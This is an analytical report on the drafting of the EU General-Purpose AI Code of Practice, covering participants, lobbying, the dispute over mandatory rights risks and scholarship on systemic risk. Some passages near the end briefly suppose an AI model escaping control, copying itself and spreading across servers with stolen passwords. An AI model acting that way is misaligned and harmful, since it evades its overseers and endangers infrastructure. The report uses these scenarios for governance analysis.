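The statement is not part of the Code, and the chairs' request for this interpretation suggests that they did not think the text had settled the matter. Guidance from the AI Office could settle it for signatories, because recital (i) also requires them to interpret the chapter in accordance with such guidance. In December 2024 the Office had suggested that the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, since systemic risk has to mean the same for every provider. The list stayed in the Code, so a company that does not sign has not committed to assessing the four specified risks or to the search through Appendix 1, although it must still assess systemic risks under Article 55.

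## Who took part in drafting the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and about a thousand other participants could comment on their drafts. The AI Office, which appointed the experts, invited applications from prospective participants in July 2024. According to the European Commission, the call was open to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, companies that build products on them, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The AI Office checked whether each applicant was eligible.

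### How the drafting worked

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the first plenary, or full meeting, online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants could join more than one of the four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered models with systemic risk, and their chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

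In each of three rounds, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups and collected written comments. Member state governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board, and public bodies from around the world attended as observers.

The schedule was tight. The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the first draft came out on Thursday 14 November 2024 and that the working groups began to discuss it the following Monday. The European Commission allowed 27 days for written comments on the second draft, including Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. Both periods were longer than the two weeks it had promised in the call.

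Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round because, the Commission said, the Code is mainly addressed to them. *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) announced the first workshop for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs based that draft partly on the workshop and partly on a public written consultation, which drew about 430 responses. Providers were therefore the only group that could discuss the Code with the chairs in a meeting of their own before there was a text.

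The exact number of participants is unclear. When the work ended in July 2025, the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 stakeholders for 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses, in a message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On the same day, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gave the number of stakeholders as "over 1,000". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. Some of these totals probably count individuals, so a large organisation may appear several times.

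### The nine experts behind the safety chapter

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, AI in medicine and science, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, AI governance, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, systems designer, formerly at the UK's AI Safety Institute |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, machine learning, University of Montreal | Daniel Privitera, AI policy, KIRA Center in Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, AI researcher and former UK government adviser |
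| Internal risk management | Marietje Schaake, technology policy, Stanford University, and former member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung, AI governance, Centre for the Governance of AI; Anka Reuel, computer science, Stanford University |

Several of the nine had published work on extreme risks. Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Anderljung was lead author on the July 2023 paper on frontier models that probably inspired the Act's compute threshold.

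But their published work also covers rights and democracy. Ziosi has studied bias in a predictive policing tool, and Schaake's book *The Tech Coup* (2024) is about the power of technology companies over democratic institutions. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Privitera was one of its lead writers. Rights groups later quoted that report to argue against the third draft of the Code, because the report lists biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms from general-purpose AI that are "already well established".

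In their joint statement on the final chapter, published with the European Commission's text, the experts also asked for a reporting channel for whistleblowers, a unit to follow frontier AI developments, and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They did not mention discrimination or ask for more staff with expertise in fundamental rights. These omissions are weak evidence of their priorities, since the statement is short and is about supervising a small number of very capable models. The statement also does not show how any of the nine argued about the risk list.

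Three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, criticised the rules as prescriptive and described the groups as "led by members of civil society". That description is imprecise, because although Privitera and Anderljung came from non-profit organisations, all three chairs of the safety groups worked at universities.

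### Participants on both sides, and some who argued for both

The main rights-focused participants included CDT Europe, the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, and Article 19, which defends freedom of expression. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the second draft had made risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment optional for providers. Reporters Without Borders was concerned about deepfakes, propaganda and false information produced by language models, and eventually left the process.

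The Future of Life Institute is the clearest example of a participant focused on catastrophic risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The Future Society and the think tank Pour Demain also work on the safety of advanced AI, but their conduct in the drafting only partly fits that description.

Both signed 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, after the third draft. The 16 signatories also included CDT Europe, Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and several academics. They objected to the weaker status of risks to fundamental rights and children, and wanted these added to the mandatory list. They did not ask the chairs to remove loss of control or any other catastrophic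 risk from it.

This is the best evidence that the two camps could work together on the Code. It does not show that The Future Society and Pour Demain considered discrimination as urgent as loss of control, since organisations often sign letters to support their allies. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, but that alone is no reason to think it opposed the demands.

Torchio and Goodger (2025) also combined the two concerns in their September policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. They recommended that companies send the AI Office interim reports on their models before release, to help it spot dangerous capabilities in time. They also wanted the list to include more types of fundamental rights risk, such as discrimination. They thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, though neither organisation necessarily endorsed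 every recommendation.

Some participants fit neither label. One organisation joined the groups on risk assessment and technical mitigation to advocate for people with disabilities, and published its suggestions as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. It wanted developers to report how well their models work with screen readers and other assistive technology, and to test them in simulated hospitals and special-education classrooms. It also asked for tests of city services under emergency conditions. The same test could address both concerns, because a failure could exclude a blind passenger from public transport or endanger a whole city.

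The European Writers' Council followed the drafting mainly because of copyright, but it also signed the joint letter on fundamental rights and children. The number of organisations supporting a demand is therefore a poor guide to how many of them specialise in the issue.

Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A team that small would clearly struggle to keep up with four working groups and drafts that changed every few months. An anonymous employee of an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the largest technology companies' policy teams outnumbered those of all the civil society organisations combined, though this was one participant's impression and not a count.

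### Complaints about access

Companies and civil society groups each complained that the process favoured the other. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The investigators replied that companies had much better access to the chairs.

Both claims can be true. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, which suggests that just over 30 participants were on it. About 350 other organisations took part in drafting the Code, so Google was right about the numbers. But those 350 included other businesses, campaigners and academics, and none of them could attend the provider workshops.

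Their own meetings allowed much less discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though some participants said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During the meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. This system lets a chair run a meeting of several hundred people, but makes it hard to challenge an answer or explain a technical point. It also favours questions that many participants share over those only a specialist would think to ask.

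Some participants also struggled to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said she had requested a full list of individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone in the plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said that officials told them to expect only minor changes. By then the chairs had removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

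The Commission rejected the accusation of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which reserves the workshops for providers. A better defence of the provider-only workshops is that providers would have to carry out the Code's measures and knew things about their models that the chairs needed to hear. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

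That defence is stronger for the early rounds than for the last months, when the chairs were finishing the text in private. Kroet (2025) reported in late June 2025 that the AI Office planned to persuade companies to sign at a workshop where they would discuss the final Code, which the Commission did not publish until 10 July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. Torchio and Goodger heard from experts in the working groups that the Commission had become less transparent around the time of the third draft, but concluded that it had mostly managed an inclusive process well.

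Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl objected to the contract under which the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS helped the AI Office. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft to introduce its AI assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services, and CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

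According to the investigators' sources, the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. They do not seem to have written the Code, but their summaries could have affected what the chairs noticed, especially with more than 1,600 responses to read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that business ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but he thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared theirs to the Commission.

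### Influence outside the meetings

Some of the lobbying would not appear in attendance lists. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The chairs later removed it from the mandatory list.

The timing fits the investigators' conclusion that the companies got their way, and the identical wording points to coordination or a common source. But the chairs gave their own reasons for the change and may have reached the same view independently. Proving influence would require evidence that the companies' argument reached the chairs and changed their minds.

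Written comments could help to answer that question, but most remain unpublished. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for them through AsktheEU, a website for requests for access to EU documents. In its reply, the Commission listed the types of documents it held and asked him to limit his request to 15. His answer gives approximate numbers for five of the feedback forms:

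| Draft | General comments | Comments on risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | No separate figure |
| Second | 229 | 150 |
| Third | 158 | 107 |

Responses to the general form fell by more than half between the first and third drafts. Participants may have grown tired, lost faith in the process, or moved their comments to the forms for individual working groups. The response rate for the third draft was about 16% if the pool was 1,000 individual participants, or about 40% if it was 400 organisations. Neither rate shows how many responses concerned discrimination and how many concerned loss of control, or which side supplied better evidence.

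The Commission also held minutes of five workshops, though it is unclear from Carvalho's list whether these were the provider workshops. Minutes may not show who persuaded the chairs either, because the first provider workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission later sent Carvalho three batches of files. If these include the comments on risk assessment, researchers could compare the comments with successive drafts to see whose wording the chairs adopted. They would still miss arguments that companies made only to national governments or in private meetings with the Commission.

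## The dispute over making rights risks mandatory

Most comments on the Code's drafts remain unpublished, but some participants published their arguments about the risk list. The dispute peaked in March 2025, when the third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Rights-focused groups wanted that list to include risks to fundamental rights, sexual abuse images of children, and intimate images made without consent.

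### The case for a mandatory entry

The simplest argument for making rights risks mandatory came from Recital 110 of the AI Act, which lists harmful bias and harm to privacy among its examples of systemic risk. In a brief of 18 March, CDT added that the recital attributes these examples to "international approaches", which the Act requires any code of practice to take into account. But the recital does not establish that every provider must assess discrimination for every model, because it also lists major accidents, which the chairs had also left off the mandatory list.

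CDT also cited other parts of the Act to support its argument. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules if technical standards do not adequately address those rights. CDT thought it odd that a standard could fail on this ground when the Code could not. These provisions show that lawmakers wanted rights to count in the supervision of general-purpose AI models. They do little to establish which risks are systemic, since a provider may have to report an incident that harmed one person.

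The practical argument was stronger. Under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. If the developer of the hiring model decided that bias was not a systemic risk, an assessor could spend months testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons without comparing any CVs to check for bias. The draft did not require the assessor to question the developer's decision.

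Companies that build on the model would also have known less about it. The draft required providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this documentation with customers. It included a general promise to share whatever customers needed to understand the model, but CDT doubted that this would lead providers to volunteer such details. The 5Rights Foundation letter predicted that providers would argue they did not have to tell customers about risks they had not selected. Each of the thousand vendors would then have to look for the same bias on its own.

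The letter's signatories also argued that rights harms start in the model, because they depend on how developers train and fine-tune it. CDT cited research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This is good evidence that bias can be related to capability. But a harm that grows with capability is not necessarily *specific* to the most capable models, since weaker ones may already cause it to a lesser degree.

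Other groups made similar complaints. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) told the AI Office that the draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act. The human rights organisation WITNESS objected in *EU AI Act* (2025), and Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris objected in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025). These texts were not all independent. Harris, for example, had also signed the 5Rights letter.

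### The legislators' letter

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. Most of them had been shadow rapporteurs, who follow a law for their political group. Meyer (2025) published the full letter in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

| Signatory | Role in the negotiations | Political group |
|---|---|---|
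| Brando Benifei | Rapporteur | Socialists and Democrats |
| Carme Artigas | Negotiator for the Council under the Spanish presidency | None; she represented governments |
| Axel Voss | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee; rapporteur, legal affairs committee | European People's Party |
| Deirdre Clune | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee | European People's Party |
| Petar Vitanov | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee | Socialists and Democrats |
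| Svenja Hahn | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee | Renew Europe |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee | Greens/European Free Alliance |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee | Greens/European Free Alliance |

They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary", and said the negotiators had never intended this. They worried that providers might adopt more extreme political positions, help manipulate elections, contribute to discrimination, restrict access to information or spread illegal content. They also cited EU case law under which only the legislature may decide the essential rules of a law. They wrote that Virkkunen should reject the Code if necessary.

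They mainly argued that the chairs had confused the test for whether a model is covered with the risks its provider must assess. In their view, a model enters the stricter tier because of its capabilities or reach, and its provider must then assess any systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights, even if the risk does not come from advanced capabilities.

They drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act. A platform falls under that Act's strictest rules because of its size, and it must then assess several kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. They argued that the systemic risks of a designated AI model are likewise significant by nature and need no further narrowing by severity or significance.

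Articles 51 and 55 of the AI Act do separate these two questions. But the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) begins with "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so lawmakers linked the risks themselves to capabilities, not only the test for which models are covered. The signatories quoted the definition's list of protected interests but left out those opening words. The words were already in the draft that the Spanish presidency, for which Artigas negotiated, sent to governments in November 2023.

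This also weakens the analogy, because Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not require that risks to rights come from unusually advanced technology. The analogy is more useful for deciding whether the model or each separate risk must have the market impact, which is unclear. If the signatories were right, a developer could not dismiss hiring bias by arguing that the bias had too little effect on the market.

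"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, because the European Commission's third draft still required signatories to select any of these risks that met its conditions and to document the selection in a report on the model. But the chairs' own note to the draft had made that misunderstanding more likely.

The third draft also partly answered the point about case law, because signatories had to recognise that a gap in the Code did not free them from their duties under the Act. Companies may still treat the Code as a full list of their duties. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* said that regulators would assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the law. This is too strong, since the final Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But a company that believes the claim has little reason to look for risks that the Code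 leaves out.

The letter is valuable but limited evidence of what lawmakers meant. Its signatories came from four political groups and took part in the negotiations. But they wrote it 15 months after the deal, in a dispute they wanted to win, and no detailed public minutes exist to check their memories against. Seven of the eight had negotiated for Parliament, and the eighth, Artigas, could not speak for every government that approved the text.

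*AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the signatories also saw any hierarchy of systemic risks as contrary to the Act. The official replies were cautious. Meyer reported that Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, praised what the letter said about the law's scope and said she looked forward to working with everyone on the final version. The Commission reserved its position. Benifei, who met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, thought there was room for improvement. He also suspected that US pressure was behind the weaker draft.

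### The case against

Nobody published an equally detailed case for keeping rights risks off the mandatory list. The chairs explained their choice in notes to the drafts and on their website, while Google and Microsoft lobbied governments in confidential papers. No catastrophe-focused organisation appears to have argued publicly for making rights risks optional, and The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the 5Rights letter against it. The case for making them optional therefore has to be pieced together from the chairs' explanations, the legal text and their critics' replies.

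The argument begins with the definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model. For that phrase to mean anything, it must exclude some of the harm that a frontier model can do. If hiring bias counts as a systemic risk once it comes from a frontier model, almost any fault in a widely used model might count. The chairs considered the link to the most advanced capabilities central.

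CDT called the chairs' interpretation too narrow, because these models can greatly amplify old risks through their scale. CDT's broader reading of "specific" would still exclude some risks, such as the theft of customer records from a developer's billing system, which has nothing to do with the model's abilities. The chairs' reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but Recital 110 is easier to reconcile with CDT's.

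The harm is also hard to measure. Suppose the hiring model gives CVs with foreign names two points fewer out of 100, and employers interview everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants with foreign names who would otherwise have scored 70 or 71 would then miss out on an interview. They might make up 1% of applicants with foreign names at one employer and 20% at another, and the model's developer cannot work out the share without data from its customers.

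According to the 5Rights letter, defenders of the draft argued that rights risks appear more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should address the risks. The signatories replied that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, even if other companies also have duties. They cited a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that providers can identify such risks. Such a list helps a company decide what to test, but it does not measure how many people are harmed, such as how many job applicants lose an interview.

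Still, the measurement problem does not explain why discrimination was removed from the list while harmful manipulation stayed. A persuasive model's effect on votes depends on who uses it, which audience it reaches and what else people hear, so it is at least as hard to test in a laboratory as a gap between CV scores.

The chairs had also argued that other laws dealt better with some of these risks. CDT went through the laws they named:

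- **The AI Act's rules for AI systems.** Many products built on general-purpose AI models are not high-risk. For those that are, vendors must manage only the risks that they can reasonably reduce through their product's design or by providing technical information. Only public authorities and some private companies must assess the product's impact on fundamental rights.
- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** It can apply to a model, but regulators decide case by case whether the model contains personal data. Their guidance leaves companies considerable freedom to choose safeguards.
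- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights applies only to very large platforms, and many model developers do not run one.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It regulates only the designated services of dominant platforms and does not require an assessment of fundamental rights.

CDT was right about the last two laws in the hiring case, since neither covers a recruitment firm's software just because it runs on someone else's model. Its argument about the high-risk rules was less convincing. A vendor can often reduce bias that comes from the model, for instance by hiding names before the model reads a CV. That would not help if the model also reacts to dialect or the name of a school, and the vendor may not know to check for this. The postponement of the high-risk rules also delays this partial protection.

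Existing laws against discrimination are also a weak reason to treat it differently from the risks that stayed on the list. Criminal law already forbids hacking and biological attacks, but the chairs still wanted AI companies to assess whether their models could help with them.

Finally, each mandatory risk requires scenarios, tests and usually outside evaluators, and few people can do this work well. The final Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With one evaluation per risk, four risks would take 80 days of evaluation time, and separate entries for ten rights would bring the total to 280. Teams can work in parallel, but they would still need more specialists. This is a reasonable objection to a long list, but a much weaker one to a single entry for discrimination, which would bring the total to only 100 days and was the only rights risk the first two drafts had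 required.

The chairs also kept the list short to make compliance "as easy as possible", as they put it in an explanation quoted in the 5Rights letter. They wanted to use a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The letter's signatories answered that only one of the company frameworks cited contained a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Relying on existing frameworks therefore lets companies keep omitting the same risks.

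### Hugging Face's third position

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, thought the chairs had chosen the wrong priorities from the beginning. Its response to the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), criticised the risk list for favouring "remote and speculative risks". The company said loss of control lacked a clear definition or threat model, and did not consider automated AI research a risk in itself.

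Hugging Face was more concerned about unintended harm from companies using immature AI on a huge scale. One example was faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage, like the one caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. Another was the combined harm to one group of people from biased models in several public services. Hugging Face suspected that the chairs had preferred the other risks because large developers already worked on them and would accept them more readily.

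Still, Hugging Face did not side with the groups that wanted a mandatory entry for discrimination. It thought discrimination was better supported by evidence than most of the risks in the first draft, but questioned how far anyone could measure it in a model outside a particular use. It wanted independent researchers to develop shared methods first, with information from developers.

After the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) asked the chairs to keep only cyber offence mandatory and move weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the appendix of other risks, at least until a review in two years. Hugging Face argued that small developers could not prove they had been careful about risks that nobody knew how to measure, whereas large companies could afford to produce results that looked relevant. The chairs expected the rules to apply to only a few companies, but Hugging Face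 replied that small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art models.

Hugging Face had an interest in lower costs for the small developers who use its services, but its point about measurement does not depend on that interest. Its proposal is harder to reconcile with the law, since Recital 110 names weapons and problems of control, and the definition covers foreseeable harm. Hugging Face also relied on a study of whether the AI models of the time posed an immediate biological risk. The next generation of models can make such evidence outdated. Under the final Code, signatories are instead to consider trends in AI research and use when they identify systemic risks.

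### What the final Code changed

The July 2025 text met some of the demands from the rights side, but neither its main demand nor Hugging Face's.

| Demand | Who made it | Result in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Require providers to consider risks to fundamental rights | Legislators, CDT, 5Rights signatories | Mostly met: they must look for such risks, then decide whether they are systemic |
| Put rights risks on the mandatory list | CDT, 5Rights signatories | Not met: the same four risks remain |
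| Stop excluding risks that are not specific to high-impact capabilities | Legislators, CDT | Not met: this is now an "essential characteristic" |
| Have outside assessors check for risks the provider missed | CDT | Not met: they evaluate the risks the provider has identified |
| Give companies that build on a model more information | CDT | Partly met: they can request what they need, usually within 14 days |
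| Publish safety documents by default | CDT | Not met: providers publish summaries where necessary |
| Take weapons, manipulation and loss of control off the mandatory list | Hugging Face | Not met |

The hiring vendors' right to request information is useful only if the developer has that information. A developer that has never tested its model for bias can reply within 14 days that it has no results. The final Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly. But this access is for evaluating the systemic risks that the company has identified, so a researcher who wants to study hiring bias may not be entitled to it.

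The improvements came after the letters, but the letters may not have caused them. Schaake's reply and Benifei's meeting show only that the objections reached people who could change the text. The chairs were also considering many unpublished comments on the third draft, and officials who had to judge whether the Code was adequate may have raised the same problem. Any effect the letters had was limited, because the chairs kept the capability test that the legislators had attacked.

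People concerned with AI safety reacted favourably. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker praised the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies and described the four specified risks as non-negotiable. The chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in vice-chair Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), though they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

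Benifei and Michael McNamara, who together led Parliament's working group on the AI Act, also welcomed the result, although it still lacked much of what Benifei had asked for in March. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they thought the chairs had balanced the concerns of industry and civil society despite heavy lobbying. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they called the text a compromise and a "first level of protection", and worried about how it would be implemented.

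ALLAI, which had worked on the safety chapter, gave the Code a mixed verdict in *GPAI Code of Practice*. It was satisfied that the Code no longer treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. That seems too generous, since a company can still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

ALLAI objected more strongly to letting companies judge a systemic risk acceptable, because it considers all such risks unacceptable. The Act does not go that far, because it requires mitigation, which usually leaves some risk. ALLAI also criticised the Code for letting companies set the limits themselves. It wanted any company that releases a model despite a systemic risk to show what public benefit justifies the release.

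## What legal and philosophical analysis says about the shared concept

Participants in the drafting of the Code argued mostly about the word "specific", while scholars have written more about "systemic" and whether it means the same thing in both laws. Palumbo thinks the laws are similar enough to count as a single regulatory approach. Both aim to protect social systems, such as public debate, and both leave companies to decide, under the Commission's supervision, which dangers to those systems matter and how to respond. He acknowledges that a model with few customers can fall under the AI Act because of its capabilities, whereas a platform qualifies only because of its reach. He thinks this difference has more to do with how a risk spreads than with the kind of harm lawmakers wanted to prevent.

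Strong evidence supports a shared procedure, since both laws require companies to assess and mitigate risks under the Commission's supervision. The evidence for a shared concept is weaker because it depends partly on reading phrases like "society as a whole" so broadly that the differences between the two laws' lists of protected interests no longer matter.

### Risk from a system and risk to a system

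A risk can be systemic because it comes from a system, such as a widely used AI model, or because it threatens a system that society depends on, such as the labour market. Palumbo thinks the laws cover both. He argues that if coming from a system were enough, lawmakers would not have needed a new category, since anyone assessing an ordinary risk would already consider how it spreads. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers may have wanted the category simply to give the largest companies heavier duties.

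The choice between these meanings matters in the hiring case. If a risk only has to come from a system, every applicant whom the shared model wrongly marks down counts, and the developer can look for such errors by comparing CVs. But as with the journalist's deleted post, this meaning sets no obvious lower limit on the harm that counts. If the risk has to threaten a system, the developer could argue that 10,000 wrongful rejections among two million applicants leave the labour market working much as before. One answer, suggested by Palumbo, is that the system to protect is the one people need to enjoy their rights, which here would be fair access to work. A labour market that fills every vacancy could still fail that test if one ethnic group were shut out wherever its members applied.

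The same distinction applies to loss of control. An escaped model that steals computing time from one small firm is a risk from a system, even if nothing else happens. The escape becomes a risk to a system if the model could disrupt hospitals or electricity grids, or if people could no longer govern the technology they had built.

An AI developer is much better placed to study the risk from its model than the risk to society. It can test whether the model tries to copy itself, but it does not know how well a hospital on the other side of Europe protects its passwords. It can measure a gap between CV scores, but it cannot see how many employers rely on them. A company that tests only its own model could therefore miss most of the danger, whether the concern is catastrophic harm or fundamental rights.

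### Cascades and shared flaws

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario's *Regulating the Undefined* (2025), on which Palumbo draws, defines a system more precisely, as a set of interconnected components that function as a single unit. Systemic risk concerns interdependent failures, where one component's failure brings down others in a cascade. The idea comes from the mathematical study of systems that change over time and can apply to a power grid as well as a bank.

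A simple calculation (not theirs) shows why cascades are hard to predict. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

At *r* = 0.5 the total is two failures, at 0.9 it is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and in practice failures could continue until few components were left. A small increase in how closely a system's parts are connected can therefore make it much more dangerous, and its past record may give little warning.

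Loss of control fits this account well. An escaped model might use passwords from one server to enter others, and its spread would die out if it gained access to an average of 0.9 new servers from each one but could keep growing at 1.1. The hiring case fits less well. The thousand vendors share a flaw, a biased tool, but no vendor's failure caused another's, so *r* is zero and there is no cascade among them. A cascade could still develop in an applicant's life if one wrongful rejection left a gap in her CV and the gap lowered her score with the next employer.

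The account is also hard to apply to society as a whole. A bank supervisor can list the banks and find out which ones owe each other money, but nobody has a list of the components of civic discourse or an agreed test for when it has failed. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario conclude that no unified theory of systemic risk exists for society as an interconnected system. In this sense, the Digital Services Act regulates something undefined. Palumbo notes that the Commission's guidelines on elections do not supply a definition either, because they are written as if readers already share an understanding of systemic risk.

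*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem": different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled method for reconciling them. In the hiring case, a computer scientist might measure the gap between scores, a sociologist might study whether people stop applying for certain jobs, and a lawyer might ask whether the employer can justify the difference. All three could do their work well and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic, and better data may not settle the disagreement. Regulators can either promote one method or tolerate several for a while, but tolerating several makes it harder to tell whether an assessment is defensible or merely convenient.

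### Four levels of failure

Hacker and colleagues propose a definition of systemic risk that includes shared flaws as well as cascades. They draw on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to derive four criteria: the scale of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread. They also distinguish four levels at which AI can produce such a risk.

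| Level | How the failure spreads | Example from Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many users depend on one model and inherit its faults | A biased language model used in hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Separate models fail together, often because they have similar designs or training data | Financial firms' models all react to market stress in the same way |
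| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what the model produces | Grok, xAI's chatbot, generating non-consensual intimate images on X |
| Model and institution | A public or financial institution builds the model into its decisions | Predictive policing that sends officers to places that past bias made prominent in the data |

The hiring case belongs at the single-model level. Loss of control could also begin there, but an escape involving many autonomous AI agents would belong at the multi-model level, which includes coordinated failures among such agents. Most versions of loss of control would also meet the four criteria, since the harm could be vast, collective, irreversible and hard to contain. The framework can therefore cover both concerns without relying on the idea of a frontier model.

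The four criteria are less useful for deciding which risks to leave out. Hacker and colleagues do not specify how many of them a risk must meet, and every example they test in detail is systemic. They do exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder, as long as such errors remain exceptional. But this exclusion relies mainly on scale, which was already the easiest criterion to understand.

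### What the examples show under each law

To compare the laws, Hacker and colleagues had to decide what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. They would prefer to include anything that advanced models can do, but conclude that the AI Act better supports a test of degree. Under this test, a risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. A risk can still qualify if older models pose it to a clearly lesser degree.

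Their conference version, presented in June 2026, applies both laws to three examples.

| Example | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered by name in Article 34 | Covered in their view, although the evidence on whether advanced models are more biased is mixed |
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | Covered when a very large platform uses the model, for example if it invents voting rules | Doubtful, because more advanced models tend to make fewer such errors |
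| Environmental harm | Covered indirectly, through health and fundamental rights | Covered in their view, because the most advanced models use disproportionately more energy and water |

The conclusion about discrimination rests on conflicting studies. Some training methods reduce openly expressed bias in large models, but other research finds that implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. The paper citing this research argues that advanced models are likely to do more damage regardless, because people trust them more and use them for more purposes. That argument concerns total harm, and it leaves unclear whether an advanced model treats an individual applicant worse than an older model would.

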